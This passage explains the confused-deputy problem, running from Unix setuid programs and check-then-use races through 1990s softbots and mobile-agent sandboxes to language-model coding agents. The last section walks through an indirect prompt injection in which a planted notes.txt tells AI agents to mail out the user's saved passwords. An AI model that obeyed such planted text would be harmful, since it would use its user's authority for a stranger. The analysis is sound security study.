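The Tymshare compiler was not malicious, and its user caused the damage through authority the company had given the compiler. A Trojan horse is a malicious program whose author abuses the authority of the person who runs it. The four conditions do not fit Trojan horses well. Drake lacks access to Doe's file and the utility has it, but Drake sends the utility no request because the harmful instructions are already inside it. The two cases are harder to distinguish in language-model agents, which may take instructions from text they read.

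One program could have both problems. Suppose a dishonest programmer had hidden code in FORT that copied each user's private files into SYSX. The code would read the files with the user's authority and write the copies with the home files license. An inspector who found that code would recognise it as harmful, but would see nothing wrong with the honest compiler's debugging code without knowing about the license.

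Switching hats doesn't protect against a Trojan horse, because a hostile program can choose whichever authority it needs. Using capabilities does help, provided the compiler no longer also runs with all the user's permissions. A hostile compiler with capabilities only to one source file, one output file and STAT cannot read the user's other files. It could still copy the source program into STAT, where anyone allowed to read the statistics could read it.

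## Setuid programs, symbolic links and temporary files

The *setuid bit*, a mark on a program file, is Unix's counterpart to Tymshare's home files license. When a process runs a program marked this way, its effective and saved user IDs become those of the file's owner, while its real user ID remains that of the person who started it. This lets people do particular things that their own permissions rule out. For example, ordinary users cannot write to the file that holds everyone's passwords, but they can run a setuid program that changes their own entry.

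### A print program with two masters

*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a setuid program, owned by root, that puts users' files in the printer's queue. A real flaw in Red Hat's print command inspired the example. The program needs root's authority because ordinary users cannot write to the queue. It should print only files that the user could already read, but root's authority lets it open any file, so if Bob asks it to print Ana's private notes, it can open them.

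Like Hardy's compiler, the print program acts on authority from two sources. It needs root's authority for the queue but should use only Bob's for the file. The print program is more dangerous in one respect, because the compiler's home files license covered a single directory, while root's user ID covers the whole machine.

An administrator can reduce the danger by making the program's owner a special account that otherwise owns only the queue. But the program then has that account's effective ID instead of root's, so it may be unable to read Bob's private files until it switches to his ID.

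### Switching user IDs

Such switching resembles the hats that Tymshare added to its system. The print program can set its effective ID to the user's, open the file, and switch back to write to the queue. When it no longer needs the extra authority, it can give it up permanently by removing the owner's ID from its real, effective and saved user IDs. It must change all three because a process can restore its effective ID from the real or saved one.

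Bell Laboratories applied for a patent on the setuid bit in 1973. Nearly three decades later, *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) found that the calls for changing user IDs were poorly designed and widely misunderstood. Early Unix had no saved ID, so a process could not drop root's authority and later take it back. The two main branches of Unix solved this in different ways. Later systems adopted calls from both branches, but some of those calls behaved differently from one system to another.

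Suppose the print program belongs to an account with user ID 7, and Ana, whose ID is 1000, starts it. The program calls setuid(1000), intending to give up its extra authority permanently. The result depends on the system. Chen and colleagues studied Linux 2.4.18, Solaris 8 and FreeBSD 4.4:

| | Real ID | Effective ID | Saved ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 1000 | 7 | 7 |
| After it, on Linux or Solaris | 1000 | 1000 | 7 |
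| After it, on FreeBSD | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

On Linux and Solaris, anyone who later takes control of the process through a bug can switch back to ID 7. If the program had belonged to root, the same call would normally have changed all three IDs on all three systems. The call returns the same success code whether it changes one ID or three.

The mail program sendmail used to run as root when a user submitted a message, and it dropped root's authority before doing anything risky. To apply least privilege, version 8.12.0 replaced root with a special group that could write to the mail queue. But the call sendmail used to give up the group removed it completely only if the process was running as root, which was no longer true. The group therefore stayed in the saved group ID, where an attacker who took over sendmail could recover it.

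To find out what the calls really did, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that put a process into each possible combination of IDs, tried every call and recorded the outcome. Three 32-bit IDs allow 2⁹⁶ combinations, but a few sample values cover every case because the kernels only copy IDs, compare them with one another and treat zero specially. They found errors in the manuals and a bug in the Linux kernel. They recommend a newer call, setresuid, which sets all three IDs explicitly. They also advise programs to drop group privileges first, read the IDs back afterwards, and then try to regain the old authority, treating success as an error.

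### The gap between checking and opening

Instead of switching IDs, a setuid program can call access(), which takes a file name and checks whether the real user ID has permission to open that file. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, trace access() to the 1979 version of Unix. If the check passes, the program calls open() with its own, greater authority. Other processes can run between the two calls, so this does not reliably solve the print program's problem.

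| Time | Event | What "report.txt" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The print program calls access(), and the kernel confirms that Bob may read the file | Bob's report |
| 2 | Bob changes what the name refers to | Ana's private notes |
| 3 | The print program calls open() as root, and the kernel allows it | Ana's private notes |
| 4 | The program prints what it has opened | Ana's private notes |

Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* race, because Bob has to make his change between the check and the use. The kernel's check at time 1 was correct, but only for the file the name referred to at that moment.

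Bob can change this in several ways. He can replace the file with a *symbolic link*, a small file containing another path, which the kernel follows when it looks up the name. He may also be able to create a *hard link*, a second directory entry for an existing file, or replace one of the directories in the file's path.

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, compare path names to indirect pointers and file descriptors to direct ones. The kernel looks up a path each time a program uses it, but a descriptor stays attached to the file the program opened. A race is therefore possible when two successive calls refer to a file by name. It is also possible when one call uses a name and the other a descriptor, unless the descriptor came from opening that name in the first call.

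For an attack to work, an untrusted user must also be able to change what the name leads to in the interval between the calls. Bishop and Dilger write *w* for the statement that this is so. For a path through directories d₁ to dₙ to a file f, they prove that

w(d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(d₁) ∨ w(d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(dₙ) ∨ w(f),

where ∨ means "or". One directory that the wrong person can alter makes the whole path unreliable, however well the administrator protects the rest. This suits Bob, because a print program has to accept paths through his own directories.

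An attacker can exploit the delay after a check even when the check doesn't concern permissions. An older mail program called binmail ran as root when it appended each letter to the recipient's mailbox. It first checked that the mailbox was a regular file and not a symbolic link, but an attacker could replace the mailbox with a link to the system's password file before binmail wrote the letter. Binmail then added the letter to the password file, and a letter with suitable contents let the attacker log in as root.

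Bishop and Dilger also wrote a tool that searched source code for pairs of calls using the same file name. On sendmail 8.6.10 it reported 24 suspicious pairs, and an analyst who checked them by hand found that 5 were real races. One let users loosen the permissions on other people's confidential files. Sendmail's next main version fixed that flaw, on systems that allowed it, by changing permissions through a file descriptor. The tool compared only the text of the arguments, so it missed any race in which a program stored the same name in two variables. Bishop and Dilger show that no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it contains such a race.

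### Planted links in a shared directory

Unix programs often keep temporary files in /tmp, where any user can create files. The directory's sticky bit stops users from deleting one another's files, but it does not reserve names. If a program uses a predictable name, another user can create a symbolic link with that name first. If the program then simply opens the name for writing, it will follow the link and overwrite the target file, provided it has permission to write to it.

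*RaceGuard* (Cowan, Beattie and colleagues, 2001) describes a variation in which the link points to a file that does not exist yet. The program then creates that file, which can be harmful even if its contents are meaningless. On many systems, for example, ordinary users cannot log in while a file called /etc/nologin exists.

At Tymshare, the user supplied the name of the file to overwrite. In this attack, the program chooses the file name itself, as the compiler did for its statistics, and the attacker controls what that name refers to. Checking the names that users submit therefore gives no protection. Checking that the temporary name is unused does not help either, because the attacker can create the link after the check and before the write. RaceGuard blocks this attack in the kernel by recording the names that each process has looked up and found unused. If the process then opens one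 of those names and finds a file there, the call fails.

The flaw was common. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, 2008) counts 450 "symlink attack" entries in the US National Vulnerability Database by September 2007, including 106 from 2005. The affected programs included Firefox, OpenOffice, and the compression tools gzip and bzip2.

Tsafrir and colleagues also discuss a scheduled job, much like the softbot's midnight compression, that runs as root and deletes old files from /tmp. The job checks that a subdirectory is not a symbolic link before deleting its contents. If someone replaces the subdirectory with a link after that check, the job deletes files elsewhere in the system.

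### A contest over repeated checking

In 2004 the usual advice about access() was never to use it. Dean and Hu wanted to make it safe without changing the kernel. They first proved that no sequence of ordinary calls could guarantee this if the program can check permissions only by name, no single call both checks a name and returns a file descriptor, and the attacker can win any race. The attacker presents a permitted file just before each check and the forbidden one just after it, so the program never detects an inconsistency.

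The proof still applies if the program opens the file first and inspects it through the descriptor. The descriptor shows the file's own permission bits, but not those of the directories along the path, which may also deny the user access.

Dean and Hu therefore dropped the assumption that the attacker always wins. Their program calls access() and open(), then repeats the pair k more times, checking each time that it has opened the same file as before. To succeed, the attacker must have a permitted file in place for every access() and the same forbidden file in place for every open(), which means switching files in each of the 2k + 1 gaps between the 2k + 2 calls. If the attacker wins each race independently with probability p, the chance of winning them all is p²ᵏ⁺¹.

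Dean and Hu suggested k = 7, which makes 15 races. An attacker who wins one race in ten then succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Their measurements made such a p look realistic. Against a single pair of calls, their attack worked 14 times in a million on a 500 MHz single-processor machine, and about 12 per cent of the time on a machine with two processors. But the protection depends heavily on p staying well below 1:

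| Chance of winning one race | k = 0 (1 race) | k = 7 (15 races) | k = 100 (201 races) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10²⁰¹ |
| 50% | 50% | 1 in 32,768 | Less than 1 in 10⁶⁰ |
| 99% | 99% | 86% | 13% |

Dean and Hu saw that an attacker who stayed perfectly in step with the program could push p close to 1, so they added random delays. They also considered an attacker who forced the program to wait for the disk, which would leave plenty of time to switch files. They thought this would be difficult because the first access() call would load the relevant directories into memory and later calls would find them there.

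Borisov and colleagues overcame both obstacles a year later. They gave the program file names that led through very long chains of directories and links, with a different chain for each call. The program slept while the kernel fetched some of these directories from disk. Unix also records when a process last followed a symbolic link, so the attacker could tell when each call had begun despite the random delays.

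At the recommended k = 7, the attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. At k = 100, it succeeded in 22 trials on Linux, 83 on Solaris and 100 on FreeBSD. If all 201 races were equally hard, 22 successes imply that the attacker had a more than 99 per cent chance of winning each race. Randomizing the order of the calls did not make the scheme secure. Tsafrir and colleagues quote Hu's own verdict that the attack had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" it.

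The same method can stretch the gap between check and use for almost any check that takes a file name from an attacker, not just access(). Programmers had often treated these races as minor because the gap lasted only a moment.

Tsafrir and colleagues revived repeated checking in a different form. The program looks up the path itself, as the title of their related report, *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*, indicates. It handles one component at a time, so no single call has to follow a long chain. They report that this defence withstood even simulated attackers who knew exactly what the program was doing. Payer and Gross, in *Protecting Applications Against TOCTTOU Races by User-Space Caching of File Metadata*, instead protect existing programs without changing their code, by keeping a record of which file each name refers to.

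### Repairs that lasted

Common fixes today have the kernel check and open the file in a single operation, or have the program keep using a descriptor once it has one. Both avoid checking a name in one call and relying on it in another.

For the print program, Borisov and colleagues recommend starting a child process that permanently takes on the user's ID, opens the file, and passes the descriptor back to its parent. The kernel checks Bob's permissions as it opens the file, so there is no gap between the check and the open. This is close to Hardy's capability repair, since the program gets access to one file, which Bob's own authority was enough to open. On their Linux machine this took 135 microseconds, compared with 3 for the unsafe pair of calls and 30 for Dean and Hu's scheme at k = 7. Tsafrir and colleagues object that neither dropping privileges nor passing descriptors works the same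 way on every Unix system, but this matters less for a program written for only one.

Temporary files need *exclusive creation*, which means that the call to create the file fails if the name already exists. A program requests this by passing the flags O_CREAT and O_EXCL to open(). A symbolic link counts as an existing name even if its target doesn't exist, so a planted link makes the call fail instead of redirecting it. An attacker who guesses the name can still stop the program from creating its file. The standard library function mkstemp therefore adds random characters to the name, creates the file exclusively and returns a file descriptor.

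A program that works through many files can open their directory once and use the openat call to open each file relative to that directory's descriptor. If someone renames the directory or puts a link in its place, the descriptor still refers to the original. The job that cleans /tmp can use a similar call to delete files. However, openat does not restrict the path it is given, which may contain links or "..", the parent directory.

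The flag O_NOFOLLOW makes open() fail if the name refers to a symbolic link. Tsafrir and colleagues point out that it checks only the last component of the path. It would have protected binmail from a symbolic link in place of the mailbox, but not from one in place of a directory earlier in the path. It also doesn't detect hard links, which look like any other file.

Linux added a more thorough call, *openat2*, in 2020. Its resolution flags apply to the whole lookup:

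- RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS refuses symbolic links anywhere in the path. This is simple, but it fails for users who have moved a large folder to another disk and left a link behind.
- RESOLVE_BENEATH allows links as long as the lookup never leaves the starting directory.
- RESOLVE_IN_ROOT treats the starting directory as the top of the file system, so a link to /etc/passwd leads to a file of that name inside the directory.

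The kernel enforces these rules while it looks up the path, so an attacker cannot change the path after the check.

All these repairs work only if programmers use them. Since 2012, Linux has offered protections that work for existing programs, and most distributions turn them on. In a shared directory like /tmp, the kernel follows a symbolic link only if the link belongs to the user whose process is following it or to the directory's owner, so a root program will not follow a link that Bob has planted there. A related setting stops users from making hard links to other people's files unless they can already read and write them.

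Symbolic links can also redirect writes by programs that have no setuid bit. *GhostApproval*, a July 2026 report by the security company Wiz, found that six coding assistants followed symbolic links when writing files, so a link in a downloaded project could redirect a write elsewhere in the user's account. Linux's protection for shared directories does not normally prevent this, because the project is in the user's own directory and the user owns its links. An agent could open files with RESOLVE_BENEATH, starting from the project directory, but this would not restrict how the shell commands it runs open files.

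The compression task also has a check-then-use gap. One command finds the files over 10 megabytes, and another compresses them by name, perhaps a minute later, after the model has read the results. If only Ana can change her home directory, nobody else can alter what those names refer to in the meantime. But in a shared research folder, a colleague could replace a subdirectory with a link, and the second command might then compress a file that the search never examined. The agent can reduce this risk with `find`'s `-execdir` option, which runs the compression from the directory containing each file, so the compression program does not look up the rest of the path again.

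## What authority the software agents of the 1990s ran with

Rodney, the softbot that compressed large files at midnight, also had to find files with one command and change them with another. Its designers knew that the results of the first command could be out of date by the time the second ran, because people rename and delete files. They treated this as a problem of planning with incomplete information, and wrote much less about the authority the commands ran with.

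### How Rodney chose its commands

Etzioni and colleagues built Rodney from four parts:

- The *goal manager* takes tasks from the user and calls the planner. It also handles tasks that wait for an event, such as a colleague logging in, and tasks that continue indefinitely.
- The *planner* works out which commands will achieve a goal.
- The *model manager* stores what Rodney has learned about the system, together with a description of each command.
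- The *executor* sends commands to the Unix shell and interprets the output. All of Rodney's direct contact with the system goes through it.

The group had described more than forty Unix commands in a form the planner could use. Each description lists the command's conditions and effects, and separates effects that change the system from effects that only add to Rodney's information. For wc, which counts the words in a file, the condition is that the file is readable and the effect is that the word count is known.

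Nobody could specify in advance every file Rodney might encounter, so the agent alternated between planning and acting. For the compression task, it could list a directory and then plan what to do with each file. If a command failed, the planner went back to its latest choice and tried another option.

The description of wc includes the condition "the file is readable", which the planner may bring about by any means. If a user had removed read permission from a file, the planner could add a command to restore it. Rodney could change permissions, since one of its sample tasks was to keep every file in a shared directory readable by the group.

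### Whose account the softbots used

Unix programs run with all the privileges of their users, as Frantz (1996) noted in the mailing-list message *Re: ideal secure personal computer system*, so a softbot started from a user's shell would have had that user's ID. This is an inference, because neither Etzioni and colleagues' report on Rodney nor Etzioni and Weld's 1994 article on its successor, the Internet softbot, states which account the program ran under.

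Rodney's sample goals support the inference. To tell the user that a colleague has logged in, Rodney looks up the softbot's "current user" and mails that person. Its printing routine also looks up the current user to find the right printer. Neither would work correctly if the softbot had its own account.

Rodney could therefore probably do whatever its user could do with files, and no more. This limited its usefulness, because only a file's owner or root can change its permission bits. A softbot running as Ana could keep Ana's files in a shared directory readable by the group, but not her co-author's files.

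The Internet softbot could run mail, as Rodney had, and also ftp, which copies files between machines, and telnet, which logs in to remote machines. A remote machine does not rely on the local user ID, so the softbot's authority there depended on the account it logged in to. Anyone could copy files from a public ftp archive, while a telnet session opened with Ana's password could do anything Ana could do on that machine. Mail needed no further password because the local mail command sent messages in the name of whoever ran it.

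The report on Rodney had listed softbots' ability to copy themselves to another machine as a desirable feature. In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) no longer saw any reason for it, because a softbot's commands already reached other machines and moving there might make it harder to keep the user's goals and preferences confidential.

### Limits inside the planner

Rodney's designers put its limits in the goals they gave the planner. Suppose Rodney has to find a file called core-dump, which it will later delete. The planner could satisfy that goal by renaming paper.tex to core-dump. Rodney's goal language therefore has a "find-out" label, which requires the planner to discover whether something is true without changing it. A "hands-off" label forbids the planner to change a particular fact. Etzioni and colleagues give the example of using this label to stop Rodney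 from deleting any file.

A ban on all deletion is too strict for a softbot that has to free disk space. For the softbot that clears the disk by deleting irreplaceable documents, Weld and Etzioni propose a more flexible constraint called *dont-disturb*. Let W₀ describe the world before a plan starts, and Wⱼ the world after its jth action. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the variables in C,

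if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ,

where ⊨ means that the description on the left implies the statement on the right. In other words, anything C covers that was true at the start must still be true after every action. The agent does not have to correct existing violations. If C says that all of a user's files are private and one is already public, the agent may leave that one alone.

To protect the documents, C says of each item f that "f is on tape or f is still a file". Before adding a command to a plan, the planner compares the command's effects with C. If deleting paper.tex would violate the constraint, it has four possible responses:

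1. *Disavow* the conflict, if the effect was already true at the start. This fails here because paper.tex exists.
2. *Confront* it, if the command has the harmful effect only in some circumstances, by making sure that they do not arise. This also fails, because the description of the deletion command has no such condition.
3. *Evade* it by making another part of C true, in this case by copying paper.tex to tape first.
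4. *Refuse* to add the command, and look for another plan.

Dont-disturb overrides the user's orders, so the softbot should leave the disk full if it can't find a safe way to clear it. Weld and Etzioni also define a weaker constraint, *restore*, which the user's direct orders override. Under restore, the agent should put things back when it has finished, for instance by recompressing files it decompressed for a search.

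These constraints can express rules that Unix file permissions cannot, such as "delete this only if a copy is on tape". Checking a constraint is also fast, since the time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni considered scoring every outcome instead, but an agent looking for the best score might have to examine every possible plan.

However, Etzioni and Weld described these safety ideas in 1994 as preliminary and "as yet unimplemented". The proposal also assumes that the agent starts with complete and correct information, that only the agent changes the world, and that every command has predictable effects. But Rodney's designers had observed that an agent's knowledge of a Unix system is necessarily incomplete. If the softbot's records show that paper.tex is on tape, but the user has rewritten half of it since the last backup, the constraint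 permits the softbot to delete the file.

An error in the description of a command is just as serious. Suppose the description of mv, the renaming command, doesn't say that mv normally replaces any file that already has the new name. The planner finds no conflict with the constraint, renames draft.tex to paper.tex, and destroys the old paper.tex. The kernel allows this too, because the user has permission. The Internet softbot had many places where such an omission could occur. In 1995, descriptions of commands and services, along with other background information about the Internet, made up about 30 per cent of its code, more than any other part.

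### From a separate account to the user's own

Kautz, Selman and colleagues (1994) at AT&T Bell Laboratories began with a narrower agent and gave it much less authority. Their "visitorbot", described in *An Experiment in the Design of Software Agents*, arranged meetings for people visiting the laboratory. It announced a visit by email, collected each person's preferred times, and worked out a schedule.

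The visitorbot had its own login account, and the mail system started the program whenever a message arrived for that account. Under ordinary Unix rules, the program could not open other users' private files. But it could communicate with them only by email, and they had to fill in a form that it often could not read if they made a small editing mistake. Everyone except the visitor's host objected to using it.

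People wanted buttons to click, but the visitorbot had no permission to open windows on their screens, so Kautz and colleagues gave each person a "userbot" as a go-between. For example, when the visitorbot sent a question to Kautz's userbot, "kautzbot", the userbot displayed a menu on his screen and mailed back the answer. The visitorbot kept its separate account and never needed access to anyone's display.

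The group then gave each userbot its own mail alias, an address whose messages went straight to the program. A userbot could have searched the user's mailbox and deleted the messages meant for it, but users generally objected to letting a program delete their incoming mail automatically. A userbot that could only read the mailbox would have left it full of messages between bots.

The program still ran under the user's ID, which let it open windows on the user's display. On a typical Unix system, that ID also lets a program delete the user's mail. Because of the alias, a userbot didn't need to touch the mailbox, which probably reassured people, but the userbot still had the authority they had objected to.

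### Which of these agents were deputies

A userbot is a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it holds its owner's authority and acts on messages from other people and programs. Kautz and colleagues suggest that a userbot could give out its owner's home telephone number to faculty members in the owner's department and people in the owner's address book. The userbot would keep such information in a directory that others cannot read. Borenstein, in *EMail With A Mind of Its Own*, warns that mail is trivial to forge in most environments, so a stranger could request the number in a professor's name. A userbot that trusted the sender's address would then read the private file for the stranger.

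Kautz and colleagues argue that userbots are secure as long as the routine for handling each type of message is secure. Each message is labeled with its type, such as a request to choose between alternatives, and the userbot runs its own code for that type, never code from the message. They concede that securing the routines is "a non-trivial condition", but think it is easier than guaranteeing that every program arriving by email is harmless.

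This seems right for the few types they had needed, which were for requesting a choice or help, or passing on information. It would be harder to sustain as the types multiplied. A new type for requesting a named file from the userbot would need a rule about which files each sender may have. Without that rule, the design would repeat the mistake in Hardy's compiler.

Rodney mostly avoids this problem because it takes its goals from its user. It reads a lot of text that other people control, such as directory entries and lists of files, but the executor turns command output into facts for the model manager, so a sentence in a file could not give Rodney a new goal. False facts could still mislead it. Someone who planted a false address for Mitchell might receive the budget memos, and this could count as a confused deputy attack under Rajani and colleagues' definition.

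The Internet softbot was more exposed, because it also accepted request forms by email. If it acted on a form without checking who sent it, a stranger could have used all of the softbot user's authority. Etzioni and Weld do not describe such a check.

### Telescript's permits

Other designers wanted agents that could run on strangers' machines. General Magic developed Telescript, a language for programs that move from one computer to another while running. White (1996), in *Mobile Agent White Paper*, explains the appeal with an example similar to the compression task, in which a user wants to delete all files over two months old from a file server. If the user's computer does this remotely, it exchanges two messages with the server to get the list and two more for each file, so 12 files take 26 messages. With Telescript, the user sends one agent to the server, where it decides which files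 to delete.

Each Telescript agent carries a *permit* to protect the server's owner and the user who pays for the agent's work. According to General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995), a permit can allow or forbid actions such as travelling, creating other agents and charging them money. It can also cap the agent's lifetime, size and spending (counted in "teleclicks").

An agent's own permit stays with it. The *region* it enters, a group of computers under one operator, assigns another, and so does the particular *place* it visits there. The agent gets only what all three allow, as in this made-up example:

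| | Agent's own permit | Region's permit | Place's permit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create other agents | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lifetime | 3,600 seconds | 600 seconds | Unlimited | 600 seconds |
| Size | 50,000 bytes | Unlimited | 20,000 bytes | 20,000 bytes |

The Telescript engine, the program that runs the agents, enforces the result by blocking forbidden actions and destroying any agent that exceeds one of its allowances. An agent can give a new agent only rights it has itself, and must share its allowance with it. An agent can also restrict itself temporarily. White's sample shopping agent limits its trip to 90 per cent of its time and computation, so that it has enough left to return.

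Telescript permits mainly limit how much an agent may consume, and they can't specify which files it may use. White says that a file server must know whom an agent represents before letting it list or delete files, and Telescript verifies this whenever an agent enters a new region. Ana's file-cleaning agent would arrive with proof that it represents her. If the server relied on that proof alone, the agent could delete any file Ana could, much like a process running under her user ID.

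Telescript could control access more precisely for objects within the language. In another of White's examples, a warehouse gives visiting agents a *protected reference* to its catalogue, which lets them read prices but not change them. Agents that represent the warehouse's owner get an ordinary reference to the same catalogue. Giving visitors a protected reference is an example of *attenuation*, which means deriving a weaker grant of authority from a stronger one before passing it on.

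Few people could use Telescript, because every computer that received an agent had to run its interpreter, and Etzioni and Weld noted in 1995 that few did. The permits also protected hosts from agents much better than they protected agents from hosts. Levy and Ousterhout (1995) point out in *Safe Tcl* that, for mobile programs in general, nothing can fundamentally protect a program from malicious behaviour by the engine that executes it.

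### Safe-Tcl's padded cell

Borenstein and Marshall Rose developed Safe-Tcl for email messages containing programs that ran when the recipient opened them. Such a message could offer a free T-shirt, ask for the reader's size and send the order. Borenstein wanted people to be able to open these messages safely even if they came from their worst enemy.

Safe-Tcl runs two interpreters for the scripting language Tcl inside one process. The *trusted* interpreter has the full language. The *untrusted* one runs the program that arrived in the message and lacks every command that opens files or starts other programs. Borenstein and Rose added weaker replacements. For example, a program can send mail, but only after Safe-Tcl has shown the outgoing message to the user and obtained consent.

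The recipient can give the untrusted interpreter more commands by writing procedures in the trusted interpreter and exporting them. Borenstein compares this to adding a system call, which an ordinary Unix program uses to have the kernel act for it. An exported procedure is a deputy, since it runs with the recipient's authority at a stranger's request. Borenstein warns against procedures that evaluate their arguments as Tcl code, because a stranger could then run any command in the trusted interpreter.

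Such a procedure may also need to identify the party it is acting for. *Programming languages for remote agents* (Masinter, 1994) asked for a language with a built-in security model, in which an agent acts on behalf of a particular user, group or service, and objected that Safe-Tcl had no simple way to determine "whose authority a procedure executes with". *Re: Programming languages for remote agents* (Borenstein, 1994) replied that identifying the sender was a job for the mail system, which did not yet have an agreed standard for it. A program that checked a message's digital signature could pass the sender's identity to the trusted interpreter, where the message could not alter it. Exported procedures could then treat senders differently, but only if the programmers who wrote those procedures included the checks.

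Borenstein and Rose's version allowed only one untrusted interpreter at a time. At Sun Microsystems, Levy and Ousterhout extended the design so that one controlling interpreter could run many restricted ones, each in its own "padded cell". They generalised the exported procedures into *aliases*. When a script calls an alias in its own interpreter, a different command runs in another interpreter and returns the result. Later versions of Tcl also *hide* dangerous commands in a restricted interpreter instead of deleting them. A restricted script cannot call a hidden command, but the controlling interpreter can run it on the script's behalf after checking the request.

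With aliases, a user could give a script little authority beyond what the compression task needs. Suppose the controlling interpreter finds the 12 large files and numbers them. It gives the script one alias that takes a number from 1 to 12 and compresses that file, and another that mails the list to the colleague. The script cannot read the user's passwords or mail anyone else. If the first alias instead accepted a file name and opened whatever file it was given, the script could compress any file the user can.

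The padded cell exists only inside the Tcl interpreter. The kernel still runs everything as a single process with the user's ID, so a script that escaped the interpreter through a bug would have all of the user's permissions. Levy and Ousterhout's version also did not limit how much time or memory a script could use. A script with no file access could still keep the computer busy until someone stopped it, which Telescript's permits were designed to prevent.

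## When the deputy is a language model

The designers of Safe-Tcl and Telescript worried about programs from strangers. A stranger can achieve much the same through a coding agent by writing ordinary prose, because the agent turns what it reads into commands and runs them with its user's authority.

### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose Ana gives her agent the compression task and wants the mailed list to include a line on what each file contains. She has turned off requests for confirmation. Next to one of the 12 files is the downloaded notes file, here called notes.txt, in which a stranger tells AI agents to mail out the user's saved passwords. The turn might go like this:

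1. The agent's local program assembles a *context*, the text from which the model works. At first this holds the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and Ana's request.
2. The model returns a search command. The local program runs it in a process with Ana's user ID, 1000, and adds the 12 file names to the context.
3. The model returns a command to display notes.txt. The local program runs that too, and adds the whole file to the context, including the stranger's paragraph.
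4. The model produces the next command from everything in the context. This may be the compression command, or it may be one that sends the passwords.
5. The local program starts a shell with user ID 1000 to run the command. If the command reads the password file, the kernel finds that user 1000 owns that file and allows it.

Siu and colleagues write step 4 as

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ).

Here f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier actions and their results, and Mₜ is whatever the agent has stored from earlier sessions. The next action, aₜ, is sampled from the distribution that the model computes from p, Trₜ₋₁ and Mₜ.

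The origin of an instruction is lost at this step. Until then, the local program can distinguish Ana's text from the text of notes.txt because it put both into the model's input, usually with labels. The command the model returns has no such labels, and it might come from Ana's sentence, the stranger's paragraph, or both.

To check whether a command had a proper origin, a system would need the two ideal functions that Siu and colleagues describe. One takes an action and returns the inputs that served as instructions for it, and the other takes an input and returns its source. Finding the source is fairly easy for a file the agent has just opened but harder for a summary it wrote from several files. Identifying which inputs served as instructions is an unsolved problem, and existing methods for tracing a model's output back to its input give only coarse answers. Asking the model which instruction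 it followed might help, but its answer could be a rationalisation. Several passages may also have influenced the action to different degrees, so the action may not have a single cause.

### Two ways to apply the definition

Gallo's four conditions for a confused deputy fit language-model agents in two quite different settings.

| Part of the definition | Shared company agent | Ana's coding agent |
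|---|---|---|
| U, who lacks the privilege | An employee with no access to salaries | The author of notes.txt |
| D, which has it | An agent with access to the personnel database | The agent on Ana's machine |
| p, the privilege | Reading everyone's salary | Reading Ana's saved passwords |
| How the request arrives | The employee types it | The agent reads it in a file |
| What supplies the authority | The agent's own account | Ana's account |

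In the salary case, from Siu and colleagues, a logged-in employee asks the agent to show all salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work, so it answers. The request contains no hidden text, and the agent understands it correctly. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes a similar agent that helps developers across a company and can read all the company's source code. Any developer, or a thief who takes over a developer's account, can ask the agent for code from projects closed to that developer.

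The known remedy for the shared agent is to have it act with the permissions of whoever is asking. Goel recommends access tokens that carry the user's authority and no more. This doesn't help on Ana's machine, because the agent already acts with exactly Ana's permissions, which are the ones the stranger wants to use.

Siu and colleagues use the term "confused deputy" only for the first setting and treat the second separately as *indirect prompt injection*. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* counts indirect injection as a kind of confused deputy, which seems the better usage, since a party without authority has caused a program to exercise it. But "request" then needs a broader meaning, because the stranger may never have heard of Ana and has only left a paragraph where agents are likely to find it.

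The second setting also makes it harder to say what the requester is entitled to cause. If Ana asks her agent to install a program by following the program's instructions, she wants the agent to run commands that a stranger chose. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as an injection only if it both comes from an unauthorised source and leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. By this definition, a recipe that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F is not an injection, but an email that tells an agent to send out all the customer data is one when the user wanted a summary.

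Much then depends on what "serves the task" means. In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876". Siu and colleagues call paying with that card a violation, because only the user should choose how to pay. But paying with it serves the task, and any action that serves the task meets the condition on sources in their combined formula. An attacker's request may also meet that condition if it is close to what the user wants.

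### Where the comparison with Hardy's compiler fails

Ana's agent resembles the Tymshare compiler. Neither program is malicious, but each acts on text supplied by someone who lacks its authority. In both cases, the operating system applies its rules correctly and allows the resulting damage.

But the compiler had two sources of authority, its user and its home files license, and it went wrong by using one when its programmers meant it to use the other. Ana's agent has only one source, her account. The compression and the theft both rely on that account, so a way to switch between authorities, like the one Tymshare added, would not allow one and block the other.

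The agent has many sources of instructions. The compiler received a file name from its user in a fixed place, and its code kept that name separate from the name of the statistics file. The agent receives sentences from its vendor, Ana, project files, web pages and the output of other programs, and all of them reach the model as text. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, describes the ambiguity as being about what the principal intended, whereas in older cases it was about which principal the deputy was serving. That fits Ana's machine, where there is only one person to serve, but the older ambiguity remains in the salary case.

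A language model's behavior is also harder to predict than the compiler's. The compiler wrote to whatever file the user named every time, and anyone who read its debugging code could have seen that it would. Developers can't find the rule by which a model follows one paragraph and ignores another by reading its billions of numerical weights, so they can only test it on different paragraphs and count how often it follows them.

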